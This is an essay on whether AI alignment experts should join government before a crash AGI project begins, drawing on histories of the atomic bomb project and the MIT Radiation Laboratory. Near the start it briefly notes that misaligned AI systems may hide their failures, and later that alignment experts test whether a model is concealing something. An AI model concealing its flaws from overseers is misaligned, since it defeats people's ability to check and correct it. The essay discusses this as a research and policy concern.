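# How crash programs recruited outside scientists after launch, and what that implies for placing AI alignment experts in government

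## The argument for placing alignment experts in government early

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend and checking whether they do. Nobody knows how hard this will be for systems more capable than people. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, calls it an open research problem. She cites the AI company Anthropic, which has said that building safe advanced AI could be anywhere from very easy to impossible, and she warns that the problem may not be solved within the few years in which many experts expect such systems to arrive.

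In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, roughly sorts misalignment into several forms. A system may have picked up unintended goals. It may have the right goals but lose them when its circumstances change, or understand a goal slightly differently from the people who wrote it. It may even have exactly the goals its makers chose, with disastrous effects they did not foresee. Some of these failures would lead a system to hide them. Kokotajlo thinks one such failure in a very capable and widely trusted system could be catastrophic, so checking the system matters as much as building it.

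Companies build today's most capable AI systems, but in a government AI project, the state would run or direct that work. Hastings-Woodhouse examines the extreme case, in which the US government brings the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work) into a single project under its control. The government might not have to take over the companies, because the Defense Production Act lets the president control the supply of materials and facilities and compel firms to accept defense contracts. A project could use this authority to take so much computing power that private developers would have too little for large training runs. How far the authority extends without approval from Congress or the courts is disputed.

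The idea of a crash program to build AGI has had some official backing since 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds nuclear comparisons throughout government rhetoric, policy debate and the press. People who write about AI strategy also talk of "an Apollo Project". In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, the AI Futures Project concedes that such names are rather imprecise shorthand for institutions nobody has designed yet.

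Historians know a good deal about how the Manhattan Project, the Radiation Laboratory and Apollo found their people. The Manhattan Project (1942–1946) built the first atomic bombs and employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction and plant workers. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed radar for the Allied forces from 1940 to 1945 and grew to nearly 4,000 people. Apollo, the US space agency NASA's program to land astronauts on the Moon, ran from 1961 to 1972, and some 400,000 people worked on it at its peak, mostly for contractors. The Cold War drove Apollo, but it was a peacetime program, so its recruiters could not appeal to a world war.

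All three were crash programs, government efforts to build a new technology as fast as possible, with money and priority that ordinary programs lack. All three also recruited many outside scientists, meaning experts from universities or companies who were not on the government's payroll at launch. A program has launched once it has authority, money and a leader who can hire, though the date can be disputed, especially for the atomic bomb.

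### The four premises

Early placement means putting alignment experts into government posts before any government AI project exists. The case for it has four premises.

1. Notice: a government AI project could begin with little warning.
2. Time: once begun, the project could not bring in enough alignment experts soon enough.
3. Selection: the project's leaders would not look for such experts, or would keep them out.
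4. Influence: experts who arrive after the start cannot change the main decisions.

Conclusion: alignment experts should take government posts now, years ahead if need be.

Latecomers can fail because of time, selection or influence. If a project could start suddenly, any one of these problems alone would make waiting risky. The argument combines points from writers with different purposes, at least one of whom recommends something else entirely.

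The best-known support for the notice premise is a forecast in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Silicon Valley had been discussing a Manhattan Project for AI for years, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a project might work, dates the idea's entry into the mainstream to his essays. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected the response to AI to follow the same course as the response to Covid. In late February 2020, as he remembers it, almost nobody took the epidemic seriously; within a few weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. With AI, he expected scientists, executives and officials to slowly come to agree that AGI was close. A frightening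 demonstration or two, such as an AI helping novices make bioweapons or hacking critical systems, would then alarm officials in Washington, and the government would act all at once. He thought the project would probably work through contracts, much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing, with the leading labs merging more or less voluntarily and a core team of a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site.

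The period covered by that forecast has not ended. So far Washington has taken smaller steps, such as creating the AI task force described in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), and the leading labs remain separate companies. But even if Aschenbrenner is right about the date, his account supports the notice premise less than it seems to. He left open whether officials would wake up during an explosive acceleration of AI research or a couple of years before it. And in his Covid story, the epidemic surprised the government but not him. He was buying masks while the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Alignment experts who follow the field closely may likewise get much more warning than the officials who will hire them.

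Other writers doubt that there will be a sudden start. *Soft nationalization* predicts that the US government will tighten its control of the labs gradually, through regulation and other means, and will nationalize them fully only as a last resort. If so, there may be no single launch for experts to get in ahead of. A contributor to *What are your thoughts on AI policy careers in government*, an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects governments to become much more active if serious security threats emerge, for example through safety failures that do more and more damage. Failures that worsen over time would also give warning.

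The time premise has the most practical evidence. The Institute for Law & AI says in *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) that the vast majority of US talent in AI security works outside government. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security, and others work at universities, at federally funded centers such as RAND and MITRE, and at nonprofits such as Redwood Research. The institute concludes that existing hiring and clearance procedures cannot bring these people in fast enough for a national security crisis. 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit focused on large global problems, warns applicants in *AI safety in national security* that entry is slow and much of the work is classified. Its companion article, *AI policy in the US government*, notes that a security clearance can take many months. The national security article adds that relatively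 few people in the field know the full range of risks from advanced AI, but its main reasons for entering are current issues, such as autonomous weapons, cyber operations and the influence of defense spending on what AI companies build.

If an expert applies at the first sign that a project is coming, the time available runs from that sign to the last decision that alignment work could still affect. On grounds of time alone, early placement is necessary only if hiring and clearance, which can take many months but not years, would last longer than that. Slow paperwork also has less demanding solutions than a career in government. An expert could obtain a clearance in advance through a part-time advisory role, or Congress could change the hiring rules. The Institute for Law & AI wants the government to become able to mobilize outside talent quickly, and the better that worked, the weaker the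 time premise would become.

Kokotajlo's post is the main source for the selection premise. He expects the company that first builds AGI to keep it secret for some months while using it to speed up its own research. Its leaders would tell the White House, partly to protect themselves, because a president who didn't know might shut the project down after a leak, while one who already knew would see the whistleblower as a traitor. A few dozen people would be responsible for making sure the newest systems were aligned. An equally small group of company leaders and selected officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. The president would lack the technical knowledge to judge whether the system was safe, and would hesitate to consult people who had it because "each one is a leak risk". Kokotajlo thinks the White House might bring in some outside experts, but he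 does not expect many, "at least not by default".

This is a prediction that Kokotajlo says he is not confident in, and it concerns a secret company project approved by the president, not a state-run program. It can be applied to a government project because the motive is the same. Supporters of early placement can then add that an official who already has a clearance and a government job is a smaller leak risk than an unfamiliar academic. That is plausible, but a clearance does not admit its holder to every secret program, and an alignment expert in the Commerce Department could be excluded just as a professor would be. Kokotajlo's own remedy is for companies to publish what their best systems can do and the case for believing them safe, and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models, which would make it much less important who had a government job.

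The remaining argument for placing experts early is influence. 80,000 Hours observes that politicians have no time to become experts and so rely on people they trust, that informal conversations often settle matters, and that opportunities to change policy come and go quickly, which favors people already in government. *The US AI policy landscape* makes a similar case for junior posts unrelated to AI. An intern in Congress mostly answers the phone, but gains contacts, credentials and a sense of how Congress works. A new project would also make some of its most important choices at the start. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, these include who sits on a board with the power to stop a training run, and which capabilities the technical teams must report to it. She wants research on those reporting thresholds to be among the project's early priorities.

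However, the career advice is about making policy, and this kind of trust can fade before anyone needs it. Political appointees leave with their president. Senior civil service posts usually take a long time to reach, so 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step. An expert who entered in 2024 and left, tired, in 2027 would have gained little by entering early if the project began in 2028. Technical projects also sometimes give newcomers a great deal of authority because they know something nobody else there knows.

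### The historical objection

The historical objection to placing experts early is that government hiring is not always slow. The three programs needed large numbers of experts who were not on the government's payroll, and they recruited them after launch, fast enough to finish the job. On this view, alignment experts can stay in their laboratories, where they are useful now, and join a government project if one recruits them.

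The objection draws much of its force from how different the cases were. The Radiation Laboratory started with no staff. Los Alamos, which designed the atomic bomb, could barely describe the work to the people it wanted to recruit. Apollo had to compete for engineers in a peacetime economy. Neither the war nor one gifted recruiter can explain all three cases. The objection also casts doubt on the best evidence for the time premise, since complaints about clearances and federal hiring are about ordinary agencies in ordinary years. A crash program, by definition, has money and priority that those agencies lack, and it can use them to get its clearances and hires processed first.

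Even if all of that is right, it bears directly only on the time premise. How fast a program hired doesn't indicate how much warning came before it, although quick hiring reduces the harm of a sudden start. Hiring many people also doesn't mean that they mattered, since a physicist who arrives in the second year may find that others have already fixed the goal, the site and the schedule.

The objection is weakest on selection. The leaders of the bomb project sought out physicists because they could not make a bomb without them. Whether the head of an AI project would seek out alignment experts depends on what that person thought they could contribute. Some alignment methods are needed to make a model usable at all (training models to follow instructions grew partly out of alignment research), and a project would want people who knew them. Other alignment experts test whether a model is concealing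 something, or argue for delaying the next training run. Their closest counterparts in the older programs are the safety specialists, who worked to find and prevent harm from the technology. A leader in a hurry may see no need for such people until something goes wrong.

### Necessary, or only useful

The argument for early placement can support a strong or a weak conclusion. The strong conclusion is that a government AI project will not have alignment experts who can affect the outcome unless they are placed early. The weak conclusion is that a project would be more likely to go well if some alignment experts already held government positions.

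The same history can count against the claim that experts must be in government before a program launches, yet support the weaker claim that it helps to have a few there. Suppose a program hired a thousand outside scientists in its first year, on the advice of five people who had worked in government before the launch and knew whom to call. Hiring that many scientists after launch would be strong evidence against the first claim, but the role of the five advisers would be decent evidence for the second.

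Career advice on the subject has mostly drawn the weak conclusion. In *Working in US AI policy*, an older article revised in July 2023, 80,000 Hours thought good outcomes were more likely if the government had more thoughtful people who understood AI and cared about its long-term effects. It thought there was potentially room for hundreds of them, but warned of a significant chance that any one such career would achieve little.

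Even if early placement helps, its drawbacks may outweigh the benefits. An alignment researcher who takes a government post stops doing most of the research that made her worth placing. 80,000 Hours lists further drawbacks: she may lend legitimacy to dangerous uses of AI, she may have no colleagues whose main concern is safety, and a past association with one party rules her out of many posts when the other is in power. If the strong conclusion is true, a large part of this small field should probably take government posts now despite these drawbacks. If only the weak one is true, the right number may be quite small, and it depends on what the same people would otherwise be doing.

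## When the atomic bomb project began, and what came before it

The US atomic bomb project has no agreed starting date. Five dates between October 1939 and the spring of 1943 are defensible. Depending on which is used, the project began gathering its scientists either within weeks or after more than two years.

Choosing between these dates requires an exact definition of a launch, which is the first day a project has authority, money and a leader who can hire. Authority means that someone entitled to decide has decided to build the thing, not just to study whether it is possible. Money means enough for the next stage of work, without a new request for every purchase. A leader who can hire is a named person who can commit that money to people and contracts.

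### Five candidate dates

Chemists in Germany discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, in December 1938. In October 1939 President Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) treats this as the first of many decisions that led to the bomb. The committee could only advise and had no budget of its own.

In June 1940 Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) under Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution, a private research body in Washington. The NDRC took over the uranium committee and could pay universities for research, but nobody had yet decided to build a bomb.

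That decision came in the second half of 1941. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's 1945 account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth, describes how Bush got Roosevelt's agreement that fall to a broader program with a new organization and a special source of funds. On December 6, the day before Pearl Harbor, Bush's deputy James Conant told the uranium committee that there would be an "all out" effort. Only Bush could commit the money, and three scientists became program chiefs.

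The Army joined later, establishing the Manhattan Engineer District on August 13, 1942. General Leslie Groves took charge on September 17. Almost all the spending came under the Army. The Department of Energy's *Office of Scientific Research and Development* puts spending at $0.5 million under the NDRC alone, $14.6 million under the larger agency that Bush ran from 1941, and $2.2 billion under the Manhattan District. Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943.

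The table gives the time from each possible launch to the first big gathering of scientists, at Chicago in January 1942, and to J. Robert Oppenheimer's arrival in New Mexico in March 1943 to start Los Alamos.

| Launch date chosen | What the project still lacked | Time to the Chicago laboratory | Time to Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1939, Uranium Committee | A decision to build, a budget, a leader who could hire | 27 months | 41 months |
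| June 1940, NDRC | A decision to build | 19 months | 33 months |
| December 1941, "all out" effort | Army construction and most of the eventual money | About 6 weeks | 15 months |
| September 1942, Groves | Nothing | Already 8 months old | 6 months |
| March 1943, Los Alamos | Nothing | Already 14 months old | None |

December 1941 fits the definition best. *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, puts the reorganization in January 1942, but a month makes little difference. September 1942, when the project got a single commander and a huge budget, is also a reasonable choice, but it would put much of the recruiting before the launch, because the Chicago group was by then less than three months from the first chain reaction.

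Nobody was trying to assemble a large staff before December 1941, so the long intervals in the first two rows don't show that recruitment was slow. They include the period when an expert already in government might have made a difference.

### Two years of small grants

Roosevelt gave the uranium committee to Lyman Briggs, a physicist who directed the National Bureau of Standards. NIST's *The Time of the Great Depression*, part of the Bureau's official history, suggests that Roosevelt had little choice, because the government had no other real link to science and secrecy confined him to official circles. Briggs was 65, had taken the Bureau through years of budget cuts, and wasn't at all certain that it should be doing this kind of research.

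At its first meeting, on October 21, 1939, the committee heard from Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, three Hungarian émigré physicists who had been pressing for government support. The committee's report mentioned a bomb as a possibility and recommended buying four tons of graphite, which slows neutrons and so helps sustain a chain reaction in uranium. The Army and Navy provided $6,000 the following February. In April the members learned that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, the rare form of the element, and that a large section of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was now working on uranium. They put off a definite recommendation until physicists at Columbia University finished measurements on carbon.

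The move to the NDRC helped somewhat. Bush added five scientists to the committee but, on Roosevelt's instructions, kept Briggs as chairman. He also barred foreign-born scientists from membership in deference to the Army and Navy, although the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium* describes these scientists as the core of the first committee's scientific support. One member, Gregory Breit, kept consulting Wigner and Teller anyway. The first NDRC uranium contract, $40,000 for Columbia, took effect in November 1940. A year later the committee had sixteen projects totaling about $300,000, while the NDRC had approved several million dollars for radar at the MIT Radiation Laboratory.

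Some scientists left for better-funded work, including Edwin McMillan, who went to MIT to work on radar just after his research at Berkeley had opened the way to plutonium. In July 1941 Briggs's committee proposed $167,000 for a heavy-water plant (heavy water was an alternative to graphite) and only $8,000 for plutonium research. According to NIST's *World War II Research (1941-45)*, Briggs's real interest was uranium as a source of power. That June he had reassured a New Hampshire citizen that smashing atoms had so far taken "a great deal more energy than can be got out of it".

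Briggs himself asked for an impartial review in the spring of 1941. The National Academy of Sciences appointed a committee under Arthur Compton, a physicist at the University of Chicago. The committee's second report, in July, disappointed Bush.

### The British report and the change of leaders

Several days later, Bush and Conant received a draft report from Britain's MAUD Committee through the NDRC's London office, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The British had set up the committee in spring 1940 to find out whether a nuclear weapon was possible. It had concluded that a sufficiently pure mass of uranium-235 would sustain the fast-neutron chain reaction a bomb required. The British estimated the mass needed at no more than 10 kilograms, small enough to carry in an aircraft.

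The Department of Energy says the report was influential because it contained plans for producing a bomb and came from eminent scientists whom Bush, Conant and Roosevelt all trusted. Those scientists wrongly dismissed plutonium, electromagnetic separation and thermal diffusion, all of which the Manhattan Project later used.

Briggs had the British reports too. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British side, visited that summer and discovered that Briggs had put them in his safe, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-1 Committee* (2017). Oliphant took the case to Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley instead, and word reached Bush. Bush already had the draft from London by then, so Briggs's locking the reports away can't explain much of the delay at the top, though it did keep the news from the physicists who were supposed to be advising the government.

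Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, also needed persuading. He had argued to Bush that work on uranium should wait until after the war. In September 1941, after hearing Compton and Lawrence, he told them that nothing significant would happen "unless we get into it with everything we've got" (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Moving Forward*, 2014).

The December reorganization left Briggs as chairman of the uranium section but put seven men in charge of the work: Bush, Conant, Briggs, Compton, Lawrence, the Columbia chemist Harold Urey, and Eger Murphree, an engineer from Standard Oil. Only Briggs had made his career in government. Compton and Lawrence had joined the official discussions as reviewers that spring, and by the end of the year they were running two of the three research programs.

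### The groups that moved to Chicago

The program chiefs could build on existing university research. By November 1941 the government had uranium contracts with Columbia, Princeton, Cornell, Minnesota, Iowa State, Johns Hopkins, Virginia, Chicago and California, among others. The physicists on these contracts still worked for their universities, so they count as outside scientists, but many had been working on the problem for a year or more. By early February 1942 Bush's agency had ten contracts with twelve institutions, worth over $1 million, and within a month these figures had nearly doubled.

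In mid-January Compton decided to concentrate his share of the work, the chain reaction, at the University of Chicago, under the deliberately uninformative name Metallurgical Laboratory. Enrico Fermi's group came from Columbia that spring with its materials and equipment, and a group from Princeton followed. Fermi eventually led the physics group, and Wigner led the theorists. Szilard and Teller were also on the staff, and Glenn Seaborg worked on chemistry. On December 2, 1942, just under a year after the launch, Fermi's pile of graphite and uranium produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

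That is fast, and it supports the historical objection. But Compton was moving existing teams, which Briggs's small grants had kept together and given a head start. The equivalent for alignment would be government funding for research at universities and nonprofits, which requires very few people to take government posts.

Chicago also counts against a simple version of the selection premise. Szilard, Wigner and Teller were barred from the advisory uranium committee in 1940 because they were born abroad. Less than two years later, all three were working at the center of the program because officials needed them to achieve a chain reaction. Bush had begun to relax the rule before the launch, when he put Fermi in charge of a theoretical subsection in the summer of 1941.

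### What happened to the scientists already in government

Briggs stayed on the project's committees, and his Bureau took on a useful but limited job. Fermi's experimental pile at Columbia had failed to sustain a chain reaction mainly because of boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons. Bureau chemists worked out how to measure boron in graphite and how to remove nearly all the impurities from uranium oxide. By the end of 1945 the Bureau had done almost 30,000 analyses of materials for the project. A little over 60 of its staff, which numbered more than 2,000 by 1943, worked on the bomb full-time.

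In March 1939 Ross Gunn, a physicist at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, attended a meeting where Fermi explained fission to Army and Navy representatives. Fermi left thinking he had achieved little, but three days later Gunn and his director asked the Navy's Bureau of Engineering for $1,500 to start research, and got it. This was the first money the US government spent on fission, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *US Navy Underwater Trailblazers*. Gunn wanted a submarine engine that needed no oxygen. His laboratory went on to coordinate research at Columbia, Virginia and the Carnegie Institution, according to Ahern (2003), an archivist who has written a history of the Navy program.

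Philip Abelson was one of the Carnegie physicists. In July 1940 Gunn brought him a review of ways to separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, and Abelson picked liquid thermal diffusion. In this method, a tall column holds a liquid uranium compound between a hot wall and a cold one. The lighter uranium-235 drifts toward the hot side and rises, so the liquid at the top becomes slightly richer in it. The equipment was cheap and simple but used a lot of steam. Abelson became a Navy employee on June 1, 1941.

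Abelson is about the closest this history comes to early placement. He was a leading young physicist from a private institution, and he took a government job in the right subject six months before the launch. But he was in the wrong agency, the Naval Research Laboratory. Gunn had left the uranium committee by September 1941, and by early 1942 the laboratory was no longer receiving information from it. Roosevelt had given instructions to keep the Navy out of the bomb project, on Bush's advice according to Ahern. Groves inspected Abelson's columns in December 1942 and judged the work competent but too small and slow. In late 1943 the Army had the War Production Board withhold uranium hexafluoride from the Navy, although Abelson needed the compound and had devised the method for making it in quantity.

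The Army's own separation plants were in serious trouble by spring 1944. The Department of Energy's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion* traces the Army's change of course to a late-April letter in which Oppenheimer told Groves about Abelson's experiments. Oppenheimer thought Abelson's process could speed up the other plants by supplying them with slightly enriched uranium. Groves collected the Navy's blueprints on June 26, the Army broke ground on a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, on July 6, and the first columns were ready by September 15. APS's *The World's First Nuclear-Powered Submarine, U.S.S. Nautilus, Enters Navy Service* (2024) describes this plant as the first of three that the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb passed through.

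Estimates of what the Navy's method contributed vary widely. Abelson reported that Manhattan District officials thought the plant had shortened the war by at least eight days. Gunn believed the method had advanced the Army's work by a year, and his admiral, Harold Bowen, said two years. Both men had a grievance, so the truth is probably nearer the low figure. The Navy's exclusion also contributed to two deaths in September 1944, when a cylinder exploded at its pilot plant in Philadelphia while Army men were training there. Investigators put part of the blame on the Army's lack of cooperation. The Navy had tried to get seamless nickel tubes, but the Army had taken all the capacity for making them.

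Ahern doubts that politics was the main reason for excluding the Navy. The Army wanted a bomb while Gunn wanted an engine, and Groves did not want to lose staff and materials to a side project. Ahern also records that Bowen had attacked Bush's agency for taking money from the Navy's laboratory, and that Bush retaliated. Whichever reason mattered more, Gunn and Abelson were left out because of where they worked. If Abelson had stayed at the Carnegie Institution, he would probably have joined the project more easily, since Bush was giving contracts to institutions like it.

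### Who was to blame for the delay

Supporters of early placement can cite the years of small grants as a warning against waiting. When Roosevelt needed advice on uranium, he had only one official scientist to ask, and military officers couldn't tell whether Szilard was right. Bush and Conant weren't nuclear physicists either, so they waited for three Academy reports and a British one. A few good nuclear physicists in senior posts might have saved them months.

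The British record gives a rough idea of how much earlier the American project could have launched. The MAUD Committee had strong physicists and the backing of a country at war, and it still took about fifteen months to reach its conclusion. If Briggs's committee had worked at that pace from October 1939, it would have had an answer around the beginning of 1941, about eleven months before the actual launch. Eleven months is a generous estimate, since the British relied on theoretical work that nobody had done in 1939. But even half that time would have mattered in a project that took three and a half years from launch to first test.

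But Briggs was an expert in government. He had rank, experience and the president's confidence, which is roughly what someone taking an early post hopes to gain. He was also cautious, and more interested in nuclear power than in weapons. Szilard, Wigner and Teller, who understood the physics, were at the committee's first meeting, but they had no authority and Briggs did not share their urgency.

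Gunn got his $1,500 within days, while Briggs's committee took four months to get $6,000, so it is hard to attribute the delay to government scientists in general. Briggs himself seems to explain more of it than any general shortage of expertise. A better-informed adviser under Briggs would have faced the same chairman. Early placement would have helped if it had put someone like Compton in Briggs's position, or close enough to Bush to go around Briggs, which is much harder to arrange than a government job.

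### Was the NDRC a case of early placement?

Bush and his colleagues founded the NDRC in June 1940, before the United States entered the war. *Technical Reports and Standards*, a Library of Congress guide, credits that decision with giving the country an 18-month head start in using science for the war. By the start of 1941 the committee had recommended 184 research contracts. Bush was already in government when the bomb project needed someone who could take a technical case to the president.

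This was partly a success for early placement. The NDRC's founders acted on the warning of war in Europe before their own country was at war. But unlike an alignment researcher who takes a junior post in an existing federal agency and waits, they created a new agency that had money to spend and began work immediately. They also served without pay and kept their positions at their universities and companies. In the terms used here, the NDRC was the early launch of a general program of war research, and the bomb project later benefited from having the NDRC's leaders in place.

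Even so, the NDRC had no authority to turn the research it paid for into weapons, and it ranked no higher than the military's own laboratories. In June 1941 Bush got Roosevelt to create the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) above it, with Bush as director, reporting to the president. He later recalled that you couldn't get anything done in Washington "unless you organized under the wing of the president".

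The NDRC is therefore better evidence for the weak conclusion, that it helps to have some experts in position beforehand, than for the strong one. Only a few were needed at the top, and their access to Roosevelt mattered more than their knowledge of uranium. Having them there also did not guarantee quick action. Bush was responsible for the uranium work from June 1940, but he left it with Briggs for well over a year.

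## How the MIT Radiation Laboratory was staffed from nothing in 1940 and 1941

The Radiation Laboratory's launch is much easier to date than the atomic bomb project's. On October 25, 1940, the NDRC approved a contract with MIT for a laboratory to develop microwave radar, with $455,000 to start. By the end of the month the laboratory had a director and about two dozen recruits. The United States was still at peace, and hardly any of them had ever seen a radar set. On January 4, 1941, the first set they built picked up echoes from the Boston skyline.

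The Radiation Laboratory is the strongest case for the historical objection, because it began with no employees. But it already had ideas to work from, and some of the work that made its recruiting so fast took place in the four months before the contract.

### A committee without a transmitter

A radar set sends out a short pulse of radio waves and times the echo. For an antenna of a given size, the beam's width is proportional to the wavelength, according to *Radar*, the official American account published by the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy in 1945. Sets in 1940 used waves of about 1.5 meters or longer, so a sharp beam needed an antenna too large for an aircraft. Waves of 10 centimeters would make the beam fifteen times narrower. They would also solve a problem for night fighters, whose broad beams hit the ground as well as the target. The ground echo hid anything farther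 away than the fighter's height, as Allison explains in *New Eye for the Navy* (1981).

In the summer of 1940 Karl Compton, the president of MIT, ran the NDRC division responsible for detection. He asked Alfred Loomis to look into microwaves. Loomis had made a fortune on Wall Street before retiring to do physics in his own laboratory at Tuxedo Park, New York. His Microwave Committee included Ernest Lawrence and people from Bell Labs, General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and Sperry. They surveyed American radar work and found no microwave transmitter strong enough. The best American tube, the klystron, produced about one watt at a wavelength of 10 centimeters.

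Britain already had a powerful source of microwaves, the cavity magnetron. The Admiralty had begun funding microwave research under Mark Oliphant at the University of Birmingham in September 1939, and two of his physicists, John Randall and Harry Boot, sketched the device in a single afternoon that November. It is a copper block with a ring of small holes that open onto a central chamber. A magnet makes electrons circle in the chamber, and they make the holes resonate, much as blowing across a bottle makes the air inside it resonate. The size of the holes sets the wavelength. Randall and Boot first tried the device in February 1940 and had 400 watts within a day. Both were new to the field and knew little about earlier designs, which Allison thinks helped them more than anything else.

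Henry Tizard, who chaired Britain's committee on air defense, wanted American help with production and was willing to give away secrets to get it. Robert Watson-Watt, the leading British radar scientist, objected that the Americans had nothing to teach the British. After the German advance through France, the British government overruled such doubts and offered to disclose everything without asking for anything in return. Tizard reached Washington on August 26, 1940, and the rest of his mission followed in early September with one of the first twelve magnetrons ever made.

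Some Americans were just as skeptical. In July Admiral Harold Bowen, Ross Gunn's superior at the Naval Research Laboratory, had warned that British radar might prove disappointing, because he did not believe that a nation so backward in naval engineering could be so far ahead in radar. Ten weeks later his laboratory told the Secretary of the Navy without qualification that the British were ahead. On October 6 Bell Labs ran the magnetron and measured an output of about 15 kilowatts.

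### The contract with MIT

Before the laboratory had any staff, Loomis's committee and the British visitors agreed on what it would build. Its first project would be a radar for night fighters, followed by a navigation system for bombers and a radar for aiming anti-aircraft guns.

Finding a site took longer. The committee first considered Bolling Field, an air base in Washington, but the NDRC had no authority to run laboratories and could only contract with existing institutions. Frank Jewett of Bell Labs offered his company's facilities. Bush and Loomis preferred a university, and both thought MIT had the space and staff to expand quickly. Compton was reluctant because he worried about the effect on the campus, and he took no part in the formal decision. He relented on October 17, and the contract followed eight days later.

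### Lawrence as recruiter

Lawrence turned down the directorship but agreed to find the staff. He had invented the cyclotron, which uses a rapidly alternating voltage to accelerate charged particles as they circle in a magnetic field. During the 1930s other universities had built cyclotrons on his model, often with his former students, so he knew most of the people in the country who could do this kind of work. Seidel (1992), in *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense*, credits these contacts for how quickly he assembled a team.

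Lawrence approached Lee DuBridge, a physicist and dean at the University of Rochester, to be director. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes that DuBridge had built Rochester's cyclotron at Lawrence's urging. Lawrence then toured cyclotron laboratories looking for staff. He also gave up three of his own physicists, Edwin McMillan, Luis Alvarez and Winfield Salisbury. Alvarez, who tells the story in Biographical Memoirs' *Alfred Lee Loomis*, left for MIT in November and did not return to Berkeley for five years.

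The first scientists to arrive were sure they would be home by Christmas, according to Time's *The Purists*, a profile of DuBridge. In the American Institute of Physics interview *Edwin McMillan* (1972), McMillan recalls that Lawrence spoke of a few months, though McMillan himself never believed it. McMillan left behind the design of a giant new cyclotron and his work toward plutonium, which Glenn Seaborg took over. Agreeing to leave for a few months is easier than agreeing to leave for five years, and nobody yet knew whether microwave radar would work.

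The recruiters were also lucky that MIT was about to host a conference on nuclear physics, which opened on October 28, three days after the contract. *Conference on Applied Nuclear Physics* (1940), a notice in American Mineralogist, presents it as a chance for physicists to meet the biologists, chemists, radiologists and geologists who were taking up their methods. About 600 scientists came. Loomis and Edward Bowles, the committee's secretary, added seminars on microwaves and visits to laboratories. On October 30 Loomis and Compton gave a lunch at a Boston club for about two dozen recruits, who had to sign secrecy agreements before hearing what the laboratory was for. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which later grew out of the wartime work, says in its history that the core staff had signed up by the end of the conference, eight days after the contract.

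The early recruits soon brought in others. Isidor Rabi came from Columbia with Jerrold Zacharias and Norman Ramsey. Robert Bacher, a well-known physicist at Cornell, visited around Christmas and decided to join. Gerald Tape, who worked on Cornell's small cyclotron, followed in February 1942. Tape says in ETHW's *Oral-History:Gerald F. Tape* that when Bacher left, all he knew about the place was that it was a laboratory at MIT.

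### What the physicists knew and what they had to learn

Loomis and Lawrence hired mostly young nuclear physicists on British advice. The Tizard Mission reported that nuclear physicists had adapted to the new techniques faster than professional radio engineers, who had more to unlearn.

Cyclotron builders also had experience producing the strong high-frequency power that a radar transmitter needs. McMillan had been planning the power supply for the oscillator of Lawrence's new cyclotron. David Sloan, at the same laboratory, had developed a centimeter-wave generator in the late 1930s. Seidel adds that Lawrence's people were used to long days and to working in teams on one big machine, which was unusual in physics at the time.

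The laboratory's founders knew very little about radar. Alvarez recalls that the first working radar any of them had seen was a set Loomis had built around a klystron. It sent out a continuous wave, as police speed radar does, and they scrapped it right after the demonstration because the magnetron made pulses possible. At the first group meeting, on November 11, they divided a radar set into its parts, such as the transmitter tube, the antenna and the receiver. Rabi remembered that each person then picked a part to work on, much as boys choose sides for baseball.

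The set that worked on January 4 had separate antennas for sending and receiving, which an aircraft could not carry. With a shared antenna, the outgoing pulse would burn out the detector, so the physicists needed a switch that cut off the detector during the pulse and reconnected it within microseconds to receive the echo. McMillan worked on one design that failed. James Lawson, one of the few recruits with a strong background in amateur radio, had a working switch by January 10. DuBridge then sent Washington the coded message "Mary Baker Eddy with one eye", meaning that a single-antenna set had detected the dome of the Christian Science church in Boston. Wikipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory* quotes Alvarez as saying that, if pay had matched contributions to this first radar, Lawson would have earned more than half the payroll. A laboratory staffed only from cyclotron groups might have taken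 much longer to solve this problem.

The physicists also had to learn to build equipment that survived outside a laboratory. McMillan took charge of test flights in an old B-18 bomber. Wires broke in the air, and the little gasoline generators in the bomb bay failed so often that he lost about as much time to them as to anything else. Once he dropped a newly finished unit a couple of inches onto the table and told its furious builders to check whether it still worked, which it did.

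### What the companies contributed

While Lawrence was hiring, Loomis arranged for manufacturers to supply the hardware for several night-fighter sets. The NDRC gave several firms contracts for components, and American copies of the magnetron soon followed. This outside supply partly explains how about thirty newcomers could have a radar running so soon.

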